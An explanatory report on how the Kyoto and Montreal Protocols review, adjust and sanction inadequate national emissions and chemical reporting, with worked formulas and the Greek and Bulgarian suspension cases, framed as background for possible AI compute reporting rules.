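# How the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols handle inadequate national reporting, and what that offers for AI compute reporting

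## The two treaties and what states must report

In 2008 Greece lost its right to trade emission units under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because of how it ran its greenhouse gas inventory. Zambia's consumption of refrigerant gases had seemed to exceed its limit under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. A committee under that treaty closed the case in July 2026, after Zambia corrected a counting error.

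Both treaties depend on figures that governments compile about their own countries. No international agency measures the refrigerant crossing every border or the gas leaving every power station, so compliance with a limit cannot be checked until the state reports its total. Some of those totals will be wrong. Kyoto's compliance body could take rights away from a state whose reporting fell short, whereas the Montreal bodies usually ask for an explanation and help correct the figure. The drafters of an agreement on computing power for AI would face the same choice between removing rights and helping to correct figures, if those figures came from the companies and governments bound by the agreement.

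### Kyoto: limits on emissions, and units to trade

The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005 and set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for developed countries, which the treaty calls "Annex I parties". *COP30* (Mayoyo, 2025) lists the gases covered as carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of fluorinated industrial gas. A state can add up its emissions of these gases by converting them to tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a common scale that weights each gas by its warming effect.

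The total that a state could emit over a whole commitment period was its assigned amount. Article 3 of the treaty, which the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) reproduces, gives the arithmetic for the first period, 2008 to 2012:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × agreed percentage × 5

The base year was 1990 for most states. A state that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had accepted a target of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years, and it received one unit for each of those tonnes. When the period closed, it had to hold enough units to cover its emissions.

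Both sides of that comparison came from the national inventory, the state's yearly account of its emissions by source. Statisticians calculate most of the inventory by taking the amount of an activity, such as the tonnes of coal that power stations burned or the number of cattle in the country, and multiplying it by an emission factor, the amount of gas that one unit of the activity typically releases. The result can be no better than the statistics, the factors and the people who put them together, so the treaty also required each state to have a national system, meaning the institutions, staff and procedures that produce the inventory, in place a year before the first period began.

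According to the chapter *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime*, each state had to submit an initial report by 1 January 2007, or within a year of joining the Kyoto Protocol if that was later. The report had to provide the information needed to calculate the state's assigned amount and to demonstrate that the state could account for its emissions and units. After that, states had to submit yearly inventories by 15 April. The inventory for 2008, the first year that counted towards the targets, was due in April 2010, so a mistake could go undetected for well over a year after the emissions occurred.

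A mistake in the base year mattered more than a mistake in any later year, because the formula multiplied base-year emissions. If the state in the example had overstated its 1990 emissions by one million tonnes, it would have gained 4.6 million tonnes of allowance. Understating its emissions in one later year by the same amount would have gained it one million tonnes.

In a treaty without trading, such errors would mainly have made the state that reported them look better. Article 17 of Kyoto let states sell units they did not need, so one state's errors could also affect others. Suppose that the state with 460 million units emits 460 million tonnes but reports 450 million. It appears to have ten million spare units, which it sells. The buyer can then emit ten million tonnes beyond its own assigned amount and still meet its target. Both states appear to comply, but together they have emitted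 ten million tonnes more than the treaty allowed. The excess in effect cancels out cuts that other governments paid to make at home.

As a partial safeguard against overselling, each state had to keep a minimum reserve of units, as *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime* explains. But the reserve was the lower of 90 percent of the assigned amount and five times the emissions in the latest reviewed inventory, so an inventory that was too low could also shrink the reserve. Traders needed another reason to trust the units. When Kyoto's compliance system started work in March 2006, Klaus Töpfer, then head of the UN Environment Programme, welcomed it for supporting "the credibility of the emissions trading markets", according to IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006), a notice from a professional body for environmental managers.

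### Montreal: limits on production and consumption

The Montreal Protocol is older and has a much wider membership. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, summarizes the treaty's history in *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). States adopted it in September 1987, it took effect in January 1989, and it now has 198 parties. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, which destroy stratospheric ozone. Later amendments added other chemicals, including the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that had replaced many CFCs. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 parties had ratified that amendment by November 2026.

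The Montreal Protocol has a strong record. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent. Its briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets. These claims rest largely on the parties' own reports.

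Kyoto limited what came out of chimneys, exhausts and fields. The Montreal Protocol instead limits how much of a chemical a country makes and how much it takes in, quantities that pass through factories and customs posts and are easier to count. The definitions stand in Articles 1 and 3 of the treaty, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) reprints. The central one is

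consumption = production + imports − exports

Under the technical definition of "consumption", a tonne of imported refrigerant counts when it arrives, even if it stays in a warehouse, and gas that leaks from an old air conditioner does not count again. "Production" excludes whatever a state destroys by approved methods and whatever its industry uses up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. States must still report production for feedstock, which reached 2.16 million tonnes in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

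The treaty then weights each chemical by its power to deplete ozone or, for HFCs, by its warming effect. A country that makes no HFCs, imports 20 tonnes of the common refrigerant HFC-134a and re-exports two has consumed 18 tonnes. The treaty gives this gas a weight of 1,430, so the country's consumption counts as 25,740 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The 2024 limit for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines was 25,280, so trade on this scale would have put it in breach by about a third of a tonne of HFC-134a. A single shipment recorded under the wrong heading can therefore decide whether a small importing country appears to comply.

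Governments send these quantities to the Ozone Secretariat every year under Article 7 of the treaty, so they are usually called Article 7 data. They are due within nine months of the end of the year they cover. Parties have also agreed to report where exports go and where imports come from, which allows one country's figures to be compared with another's. The comparison works better from the export side, because for 2024 parties named the destination of 99 percent of the exports they reported but the source of 72 percent of imports.

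A state's yearly figure is compared with its baseline, the reference level used to calculate its later limits. A state that ratifies an amendment has only six months to send in its baseline data. For HCFCs, a developing country's baseline is the average of its 2009 and 2010 figures. From 2030 to 2040 it may consume an average of 2.5 percent of that baseline a year, and only to service existing equipment. For HFCs, the baseline for most developing countries is their average consumption from 2020 to 2022 plus 65 percent of their HCFC baseline. Those were the pandemic years, when some countries imported unusually little, and the parties have since had to make special arrangements for states whose baselines came out low as a result. As with Kyoto's base year, an error in the baseline carries into every limit calculated from it.

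Developing countries that operate under Article 5 of the treaty, the Article 5 parties, have later deadlines and receive money from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990 to pay the extra costs of complying. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new and the rest carried over. The parties ask for Article 7 data by 30 June, three months before the legal deadline, because early data help the Fund's executive committee to direct its assistance, according to a decision on the Ozone Secretariat's site. In 2025, 74 parties met that date. Article 5 parties also send the Fund separate reports on their national programmes. These provide a second record of the same trade, but the Fund's staff still find the two sets hard to reconcile because countries may enter HFCs as pure gases in one and as blends in the other.

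### Who sits in judgment

Kyoto's Compliance Committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice and help, and an enforcement branch, which could declare a state in non-compliance and apply consequences. Each branch had ten members and ten alternates, with one seat for each of the five UN regions, one for small island states, two for Annex I parties and two for non-Annex I parties (UNFCCC, *The Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol*). Governments elected the members but did not instruct them. Under the committee's rules, members served "in their individual capacities" and needed recognised competence in climate change and in a relevant field such as science or law (UNFCCC 2005).

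Enforcement branch decisions needed the support of three-quarters of its members, including a majority of those from Annex I parties and a majority of the rest, so neither developed nor developing countries' members could outvote the other group. Only Annex I parties had emission limits, and this rule meant that members from countries without limits could not, by their votes alone, take away a state's rights.

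That committee has almost finished its work. Kyoto's second commitment period ended in 2020 and no third followed. Mayoyo reports that in September 2025 the committee's plenary concluded that it did not need to meet again unless something new required it. The treaty remains in force. Its governing body met in Belém in November 2025, and UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026) records decisions on the registries that hold the units, on the clean development mechanism (Kyoto's scheme for credits from projects in developing countries) and on the Compliance Committee's report. The Paris Agreement of 2015, which took over Kyoto's central role, has a milder compliance committee, whose work UNFCCC (2025) describes as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The set of Kyoto enforcement cases is therefore effectively complete, and climate law has no direct successor to Kyoto's enforcement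 system.

Under the Montreal Protocol, states judge each other's compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the procedure requires the parties to elect ten of their number to the Implementation Committee for two years, with a fair geographical spread. The committee examines cases and makes recommendations, but the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all the treaty's members, makes the binding decisions. In July 2026 the committee's members were Azerbaijan, Benin, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Kenya, Lebanon, Montenegro, the Netherlands, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia were overdue with HFC baseline data, and their representatives left the room while the other members discussed it.

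Seats that belong to states can also become the subject of diplomatic disputes. In November 2025 Czechia sought an Eastern European seat without the backing of its regional group, Russia objected, and the meeting ran past midnight without filling the seat. The following July, the Ozone Secretariat warned that the parties might have to vote for the first time in the treaty's history. They avoided a vote when an extraordinary meeting approved the committee's members by acclamation, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports, and Azerbaijan, not Czechia, took part when the committee met a few days later. Kyoto's experts also owed their seats to governments, so the difference in independence is one of degree. Still, a member who sits as an individual does not have to leave when a colleague's country is discussed, or worry in the same way about whose turn is next.

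### Missing, late, wrong, or not to be trusted

Exceeding a limit is different from failing to report properly. Israel reported that it had consumed 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, against a limit of 1.60, and explained that it had lifted import limits for defence and medical uses in wartime. Nobody disputed the figure, and the report itself showed that Israel had exceeded its limit. There are four kinds of reporting failure, and they call for different treatment.

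A state may fail to submit a report. In July 2026 Armenia had still not sent its Article 7 data for 2024, so the Implementation Committee could not tell whether the country had kept within its limits. A missing report is easy to detect, but it is consistent with both full compliance and a serious breach.

Some states report late. The Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe missed the same round as Armenia but later supplied their data, which showed that all three were within their limits. Under the climate treaties, *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime* notes that in one round Monaco and Ukraine submitted their emission tables more than six weeks late, and that they and four other states were just as late with the written report that explains the tables. Late reports do the most damage when someone has to act on the figures before they arrive, as a buyer of emission units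 did.

A report may arrive on time and still be wrong. States can undercount or overcount, and a state that overcounts may appear to have committed a breach when it hasn't. Other reports are only unclear. Eight parties left cells blank in their forms for 2024, which could have meant either zero or missing data. When the Secretariat asked, all eight confirmed that they had meant zero.

Sometimes the problem is the reporting system itself. The office that compiles the inventory may have lost its staff, no ministry may be clearly responsible for it, or nobody may have kept the calculations. The latest figures may still be right, but outsiders have no good way to check them, and correcting one figure doesn't improve next year's. The Kyoto Protocol made maintaining a national system a separate legal duty. The Montreal Protocol's closest equivalent is the duty to license imports and exports, which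 gives governments records they can use to compile their figures. In July 2026, the Secretariat had been waiting almost five years for one party to confirm that it had such a licensing system.

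## How a flawed emissions report became a Kyoto compliance case

An expert review team of international specialists had to check a state's report and give the state a chance to correct mistakes before anyone could declare it in breach of its Kyoto reporting duties. Most problems went no further than this review. By October 2008 the Compliance Committee had received reviews of 36 initial reports, and only those on Greece and Canada raised a formal question about compliance, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008). UNFCCC lists twelve cases before the committee's enforcement branch over its whole working life, two of them about Ukraine.

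The treaty's members adopted the rules for both stages at their first meeting, in late 2005. Decision 22/CMP.1, for example, is the 22nd decision of that meeting. The UNFCCC published the decisions on review, adjustments and compliance together.

### The expert review

The UN climate secretariat chose each review team from a roster of specialists, most of them nominated by governments. Reviewers could not be nationals of the state under review, and that state could not nominate or pay them. The guidelines also forbade reviewers to make "any political judgement". Each team had two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I party and one from a country outside that group.

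The team first checked whether the state's tables were complete and in the right format, and whether any large source was missing. The state received a draft report within four weeks of submitting its inventory and could fill any gaps until six weeks after the April deadline, so a state that submitted late had less time to do so.

In the closer review that followed, reviewers examined the state's methods, compared its figures with those in earlier inventories and, where feasible, checked the underlying statistics against outside sources. They looked for failures of transparency, consistency, comparability, completeness and accuracy. An accurate figure could therefore still cause a problem if the state had not documented how it was calculated. Most of this was desk work, but reviewers also visited each state, with its consent, at least once during the five-year period.

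Reviewers examined the national system separately, which included visiting the country before the first commitment period. They interviewed the staff who compiled the inventory, picked a sample of source categories and checked whether the archive held the records behind them. They also considered how promptly officials could answer questions. No percentage threshold defined an adequate system, so the reviewers had to rely on their judgement.

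If a state did not provide the data reviewers needed to check an estimate, the reviewers had to assume that the estimate did not follow the agreed methods. Commercial secrecy was a weak excuse for withholding data, because reviewers could see confidential data and had a duty not to disclose them, even after their service ended.

The team had 25 weeks after the inventory deadline to send the state a list of problems, which for an inventory due on 15 April meant early October. The state had six weeks to reply and, if the reviewers asked, to offer revised estimates. The team then had eight weeks to draft its report, the state had four to comment on the draft, and the team had another four to finish it. These stages added up to 47 weeks, and states whose national language was not an official UN language could ask for four more. The final report on 2008 emissions could therefore arrive as late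 as spring 2011.

The reviewers could now list a problem as a question of implementation, the formal term for a compliance problem that the Compliance Committee has to consider. They could do this only if the problem concerned a mandatory requirement, affected the state's commitments and remained unsolved after the state had had chances to correct it. If a state had only ignored a recommendation, the reviewers noted this in their report and the matter went no further.

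In its 2008 report, the committee praised the quality of the reviews but warned that inconsistency and a shortage of experts could seriously compromise the work. The review of the European Community's initial report took almost 14 months, though the limit was one year. Consistency between teams mattered because a state's right to trade could depend on a number its reviewers had calculated.

### How reviewers replaced a figure

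If a state did not supply an acceptable correction, the reviewers calculated an adjustment, a cautious estimate that replaced the missing or faulty figure. They could do this only if the data were incomplete or the state had not followed the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate.

Decision 20/CMP.1 ranks the methods reviewers could use. They started with the IPCC's simplest standard calculation, which uses default emission factors. If they lacked the data for that, they could extend the state's own trend from earlier years, alone or with a related statistic such as population. They could also infer one gas from another, such as methane from the carbon dioxide emitted by the same fuel. Failing that, they could apply the average rate from a group of similar countries. They preferred the state's own statistics unless these had caused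 the problem. Where they could, they replaced only the faulty part of a calculation.

The last step was a multiplication:

adjusted estimate = M × CF

M is the value that the chosen method produced. CF is the conservativeness factor, which the reviewers looked up in a table of gases and sources. Its size depends on how uncertain estimates of that kind usually are. For emissions, the factors are:

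| Usual uncertainty | Factor in a commitment-period year | Factor in the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The drafters derived these factors from the range of likely true values, assuming a log-normal distribution. They used the 75th percentile for a year in the commitment period, so the true figure has about a three-in-four chance of being lower than the adjusted one. They used the 25th percentile for the base year.

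Suppose a state has one million cattle and reports that each emits 80 kilograms of methane a year, or 80,000 tonnes in all. The reviewers reject the 80 kilograms and substitute a default value of 100, which makes their best estimate 100,000 tonnes. They then multiply by the factor for this source, 1.12, and enter 112,000 tonnes in the accounts. The extra 12,000 tonnes are a penalty for not producing an acceptable figure.

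For the base year, where a state gains by overstating its emissions, the reviewers would multiply by 0.89 instead. If the state had reported 120 kilograms per animal for that year, they would use 89, and the herd would count for 89,000 tonnes rather than 120,000. This adjustment could not be changed once the state's assigned amount was fixed. The state could replace an adjustment to a later year with a better estimate, if the reviewers accepted it and it arrived no later than the inventory for 2012.

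Adjustments never worked in the state's favour. If the reviewers calculated lower emissions for a commitment-period year than the state had reported, they kept the reported figure. They also kept the reported base-year figure if their own calculation came out higher.

Governments explained this one-sidedness in the decision itself, which describes adjustments as an incentive to provide complete and accurate inventories. If reviewers had filled each gap with their best estimate, a state could have avoided the cost of collecting difficult data by leaving the work to the UN. The multiplier put a state that did this at a disadvantage, which was greatest where the data were poorest. It also penalized honest states more heavily for sources that are hard for anyone to measure. Reviewers could depart from the standard factor if they thought the result too harsh or too lenient, as long as they justified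 this in writing. Governments were uneasy about that freedom, and at the same meeting they asked the lead reviewers to consider whether to limit it.

The state could accept or reject an adjustment, and silence counted as acceptance. If it rejected the adjustment, the dispute went to the enforcement branch, which had twelve weeks to decide.

### When an inaccurate inventory became a breach

An adjustment corrected the accounts but did not by itself put the state in breach. Decision 15/CMP.1, in the text that UNFCCC published, sets the line between an inventory that needs correcting and one that fails the reporting requirements for eligibility, the right to use Kyoto's trading and project mechanisms. A state failed if any of these was true:

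- It had not submitted its inventory within six weeks of the due date. For a deadline of 15 April, the last safe day was 27 May.
- It had left out a source that made up 7 per cent or more of its emissions in the latest reviewed inventory that included the source.
- In any single year, its adjusted total was more than 7 per cent above the total it had submitted.
- The yearly percentages, added up over all the years reviewed so far, came to more than 20.
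- Reviewers had adjusted the same key source in three successive years, and that source made up 2 per cent or more of emissions. A key source is one with a large influence on the inventory as a whole.

The last test did not apply to a state that had asked the facilitative branch for help with the problem before the first commitment period began and was receiving that help. The other four tests had no such exception.

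The percentage tests are easiest to follow with an example. A state reports 100 million tonnes every year. Each time the reviewers find a gap, the state fails to correct it, and they adjust the total to 105 million. The excess is

(105 − 100) ÷ 100 = 5 per cent

which is below the single-year limit of 7. After four years the percentages add up to 20, and the state still passes, because the sum has to exceed 20. The fifth year brings it to 25 and the state fails. But the fifth inventory covers 2012 and was not due until April 2014, so the review that tipped the balance could end in 2015, more than two years after the commitment period had closed.

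If the missing five million tonnes came from the same key source each time, the state would fail at the third adjustment, two years earlier. If its errors moved from one source to another, it would not fail until the fifth review. If the gap were a steady 4 per cent, the sum would stop at exactly 20 and the state would never fail either percentage test.

Even if the state in the example passed the tests, it would have to cover 525 million tonnes over the five years, although it had reported only 500 million, because the accounts used the adjusted totals. If it failed, it would also lose its right to trade.

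The conservativeness factor also counted towards the percentages. Suppose a state reports 100 million tonnes and omits a source that reviewers estimate at six million. With a factor of 1.02, they add 6.12 million tonnes and the state passes. If the source is harder to measure and the factor is 1.21, they add 7.26 million and the state fails, even though the best estimate of the omission is the same. This partly supports the committee's worry about inconsistent reviews, because two teams that chose different methods for a source of this size could have reached opposite results for the same state.

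Most of these tests concerned emissions from energy, industry, farming and waste. A state also had to submit a yearly inventory for forests and other land that absorbs carbon, but the quality of those figures did not affect its eligibility in the first commitment period. UNFCCC (2017) lists decision 15/CMP.1, read together with a later decision, among the rules for the second period.

A state could also lose eligibility without failing any of the five tests, because the separate rules on trading required it to have a working national system and a national registry (the electronic account book for its emission units). Neither requirement had a numerical threshold.

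### Before the enforcement branch

Decision 27/CMP.1 allowed expert review teams and states to start a case, but not environmental groups or the secretariat. A review team could do so through its report. A state could raise a question about itself, or about another state if it had corroborating information.

The committee's bureau, made up of the chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches, then assigned the question to a branch, which for reporting failures was in practice the enforcement branch. Until the end of 2007, the facilitative branch was specifically tasked with advising states on their inventories and national systems, so that it could warn them early. This task lapsed when the first commitment period began and states' yearly figures started to count towards a target. The enforcement branch could still refer a question to the facilitative branch at any time.

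The branch first had to check that the question was supported by sufficient information, was based on a requirement of the treaty, and was not "de minimis or ill-founded" (too small to matter or without a proper basis). This check did not apply to questions that a state raised about itself.

If the question concerned eligibility, the branch had to use a faster version of its ordinary procedure:

| Step | Ordinary time limit | Expedited time limit |
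|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| State's first written submission | 10 weeks from notification | 4 weeks from notification |
| Hearing, if the state requests one | Within 4 weeks of the request or submission, whichever is later | Within 2 weeks of the request or submission, whichever is later |
| Preliminary finding | Usually 4 weeks after the submission or hearing | 6 weeks after notification or 2 weeks after a hearing, whichever is shorter |
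| State's reply to the finding | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Final decision | 4 weeks after the reply | 2 weeks after the reply |

At full length, the ordinary procedure took about 35 weeks and the expedited one about 14. Greece's case in 2008 took 100 days, just over 14 weeks, from the bureau's assignment to the final decision. Speed mattered because a state could keep trading while its case was pending. Under the trading rules, a state became eligible to trade automatically 16 months after submitting its initial report, unless the branch found against it, and stayed eligible until the branch suspended it.

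The expedited deadlines left little time between steps. A state could send its submission at the end of the fourth week and have its hearing in the sixth, when the preliminary finding was also due. After its first cases, the committee proposed a rule allowing the branch to hold the hearing and adopt its finding at the same meeting.

Hearings were public unless the branch decided otherwise, and the state could bring its own experts. The branch relied on the review report, the state's submissions and any evidence from a state that had raised the question. Intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations could also submit factual and technical information, but they could not start a case. The branch could take expert advice, though its advisers had no legal immunity for what they told it, as the committee pointed out in 2008. The branch had to show the state everything it considered and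 let the state respond, but the state's representatives had to leave before the members deliberated.

At this point the branch could still drop the matter, as it did with Canada after a hearing in June 2008. Otherwise it adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance. The branch had to confirm this finding if the state did not reply in time, but after considering a timely reply it could confirm all or part of the finding. It had to give reasons for both decisions.

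Members had to try for consensus before they voted, and at least three-quarters of them had to be present. In a vote, a finding needed a three-quarters majority overall and separate majorities among members from Annex I parties and members from other countries. For example, if all ten members voted and four of them came from Annex I parties, eight votes in favour would meet the three-quarters requirement. But the finding would still fail if both votes against came from those four members, because only half of that group would be in favour.

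### What a state lost, and how it got it back

A state that had failed its reporting duties was declared non-compliant and had three months to submit a plan, unless the branch allowed longer. The plan had to analyse the causes of the failure and set out measures to correct it, with a timetable of no more than twelve months. The state then had to send regular progress reports.

If the failure also meant that the state no longer met an eligibility requirement, the branch had to suspend the state's eligibility. The effect depended on which requirement the state no longer met, as *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime* notes, so a state might lose access to one of Kyoto's mechanisms and keep another. A state suspended from emissions trading could not buy or sell, and neither could firms that traded with its authorisation.

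There was no fine, but a long suspension could leave a state unable to meet its emissions target, even if the reporting failure had nothing to do with how much it emitted. After the final reviews of a commitment period, states had 100 days to buy units to cover any excess emissions, but a suspended state could not do so. If it then fell ten million units short, it would also be in breach of its emission limit, and the penalty was a deduction of 1.3 times the excess, or 13 million tonnes, from its assigned amount for the next period.

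The state could ask for its eligibility back in two ways. It could go through an expert review team, and if the team reported that the problem no longer existed, the branch had to reinstate the state unless the branch's members thought the problem remained. It could also apply directly to the branch, which had to decide as soon as possible. In both cases, the rules set no minimum period of suspension and did not require the state to finish its plan first. The state could appeal only decisions relating to its emission target.

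It remained unclear whether any of this was legally binding. Article 18 of the treaty required an amendment for any compliance procedure with "binding consequences", but governments had adopted this one by an ordinary decision. Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment, but according to *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime*, governments at talks in Bali in December 2007 agreed only to keep discussing the idea. The lack of an amendment is a weaker objection to suspension from trading than to the 1.3 deduction, because governments had also set the conditions for trading by decision. A state that no longer met those conditions lost access to a market that the same decisions governed.

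### Why intent did not matter

The Kyoto compliance process did not require anyone to find out why a figure was wrong. Reviewers compared the inventory with the agreed methods, the branch decided whether the state had met the requirements, and the formula for adjustments did not depend on motive. Suppose that two states each left out a group of factories that produced 8 per cent of their emissions, one because an official misread a spreadsheet and the other because a minister wanted spare units to sell. If neither corrected the omission, both would fail the same test and lose the same rights.

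The rules on consequences came closest to considering intent in how the branch was to apply the declaration and the plan. It had to take into account the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of the non-compliance, a phrase from Article 18. "Cause" is broad enough to include deceit, but the rules do not mention good faith, negligence or fraud, and the branch had to apply both measures whatever the cause. The clause on suspending eligibility omits the phrase. Under this wording, a state that could prove an honest mistake might have hoped for an easier plan, but not to keep its eligibility.

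Leaving motive out of the findings makes sense because a buyer of emission units suffers the same harm whether the seller's inventory was careless or dishonest. Proving dishonesty would usually require a government's internal papers, which the reviewers had no power to demand. They needed a state's consent even to visit. Leaving out motive also makes a finding easier for a government to accept, since it can admit a faulty inventory without admitting a lie.

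The drawback of allowing corrections is that a state could understate its emissions on purpose and wait to see whether the reviewers noticed. It would keep the benefit unless they did, and even then it could avoid an adjustment by submitting the true figure within six weeks. Without an adjustment, the episode would add nothing towards the 7 or 20 per cent thresholds and would not become a question of implementation. An honest state with a weak statistical office, however, might be unable to produce an acceptable figure in that time, and so risk losing its right to trade.

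## The inventory-system cases: Greece, Bulgaria and those that followed

Greece lost its right to trade even though the reviewers who visited Athens thought its inventory met the reporting rules. They had arrived while the job of compiling it was being transferred, and they could not find out who would take over. The enforcement branch later suspended Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania because their national systems did not work properly. Reviewers had also found faults in those four countries' inventories.

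| State | Committee received the question | Preliminary finding | Suspension | Restoration | Days suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 31 December 2007 | 6 March 2008 | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 210 |
| Bulgaria | 10 March 2010 | 12 May 2010 | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 221 |
| Romania | 12 May 2011 | 8 July 2011 | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 321 |
| Ukraine | 6 June 2011 | 25 August 2011 | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 149 |
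| Lithuania | 8 September 2011 | 17 November 2011 | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 308 |

The committee took between 104 and 128 days after receiving a question to suspend each state. All five lost access to emissions trading and to the two Kyoto schemes that created units from emission-cutting projects.

### The handover in Athens

Until early 2007, the National Observatory of Athens compiled the Greek inventory under contract. It collected the data, chose the methods and did the calculations, and the environment ministry approved the result, according to the Hellenic Ministry for the Environment's *Written Submission of Greece* (2008). The contract, which began in 2003, also covered training the ministry's staff and handing over archives and know-how. At the branch's hearing, the ministry said the contract was meant to let it carry on with the system afterwards.

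The review team was in Athens from 23 to 28 April 2007. Filliger (2008), the team's specialist on national systems, later gave the branch an account of the visit in *National System Greece*. On the first day, Greek officials mentioned that the observatory's contract had ended and that the government had not yet decided how to proceed. The next day the team asked in writing how the work would continue and how the observatory would pass on its knowledge. It also asked to meet the people now responsible for the calculations by the end of the week.

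By 27 April the team had concluded that the inventory was consistent with the reporting requirements and the IPCC's methods. The team could not reach a conclusion about the national system without answers to its questions. On the last day, the head of the ministry's air pollution division told the reviewers that his division had taken over the technical work. He gave no details of the staff or their qualifications, and the reviewers did not get to meet them.

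The ministry was slow to provide further answers. In June it sent an organisation chart that showed the ministry in the observatory's place. In November it sent general statements about responsibilities and proposed that reviewers examine the new system together with the next inventory. Filliger's team replied that the decision on that proposal was not the team's to make. Ten days later, on 23 November, Greece submitted its inventory for 2005, which had been due on 15 April. The team listed the national system as a question of implementation, and its report reached the committee at the end of December.

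By then the ministry was moving part of the work again, this time to the National Technical University of Athens, whose chemical engineers would collect the data and do the calculations. Greece set out the new arrangement in February 2008, a week before its hearing. It named six people at the university and five ministry officials who would supervise them. The ministry would give the technical team a central file of data, calculations and past reviews at the start of each yearly cycle and take it back at the end, so that another contractor could take over if necessary.

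Filliger told the branch that this was the first detailed description he had seen and a good basis for solving the problem. But he could not say whether the new team was able to do the job, because nobody had yet reviewed its work.

The branch adopted its preliminary finding by consensus on 6 March. It concluded that Greece was not in compliance when the reviewers finished their report, and that the new information did not show that Greece had since solved the problem. The second handover raised the same doubts as the first, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), which has the preliminary finding attached.

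### Why filing on time did not save Greece

Greece's best evidence came in April, when it submitted an inventory before the deadline. Greece (2008) argued that this made the competence of its staff and the timeliness of its system "self-proved". It added that the observatory had finished handing over its knowledge and that the university's team had attended the closing seminar.

The branch replied that submitting an inventory on time did not by itself demonstrate compliance. Greece had broken a duty to maintain an organisation, and emission tables reveal little about the organisation behind them. A ministry could meet one deadline by reusing an old contractor's spreadsheets or pulling staff off other work for a month. Even if the totals were right, a reader could not tell from the tables whether the person who calculated the cement emissions would be there next year, or whether a successor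 could repeat the calculation. The branch therefore wanted reviewers to return to Athens, meet the new team and examine an inventory that the team had prepared.

Greece pointed out that nobody could arrange such a visit soon, while the procedure required a final decision as soon as the branch had considered Greece's reply. Greece therefore could not have supplied the required proof in time, however good its new system was. This is a fair criticism of the timetable, though Greece had used up much of 2007 by giving the reviewers incomplete answers.

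Greece also complained of unequal treatment. By its reading, reviews of other states had described too few staff, unclear responsibilities and missing quality checks, but the reviewers had raised no formal question in any of these cases and had sometimes accepted draft regulations as evidence of improvement. One of the independent experts the branch had invited also thought Greece's new system should be able to produce a reliable inventory.

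The final decision addresses this complaint only briefly, noting that the review rules provide for a thorough assessment. However, the UNFCCC recorded that the branch decided at the same meeting to raise the consistency of reviews with the full committee. The branch evidently thought the problem was real but did not accept it as a defence. Eight members voted to confirm the finding and one, René Lefeber, voted against.

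Greece sent its recovery plan on 16 July. The branch returned it on 7 October because the plan did not include enough information for an assessment. Reviewers had meanwhile revisited Greece, and their report of 17 October resolved the issue. They had discussed the system in depth with its staff and confirmed that the new team had received the old team's data. The ministry had also named deputies to cover staff turnover and set up its own archive, and its officials would stay involved throughout the university's five-year contract.

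Greece sent a revised plan and asked for its eligibility back on 27 October. The branch agreed 17 days later, in the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008). The branch noted that the 2008 inventory was considerably better than earlier ones, and that Greece had improved it further during and after the visit. The inventory had not kept Greece from losing its eligibility in April, but it became good evidence for the new system once reviewers had assessed both the inventory and the people who made it.

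### Bulgaria and the price of suspension

Bulgaria submitted its inventory on 13 April 2009, two days before the deadline, according to IISD, a think tank that follows environmental negotiations. Reviewers who visited the country that autumn found that the inventory fell short on all five qualities they had to check, from transparency to accuracy. They also found that the government's arrangements for preparing it and for ensuring the staff's technical competence were inadequate, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2010).

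At its hearing, Bulgaria acknowledged difficulties with both and attributed them to a lack of money and people. It had drawn up a work plan six weeks after the visit and reported progress in dividing up responsibilities and strengthening its staff. The experts advising the branch replied that Bulgaria could not complete the plan before its next inventory was due. They did not expect significant improvement to show until the review of the 2011 inventory. Bulgaria had also not followed numerous recommendations from earlier reviewers. The branch suspended Bulgaria on 28 June 2010.

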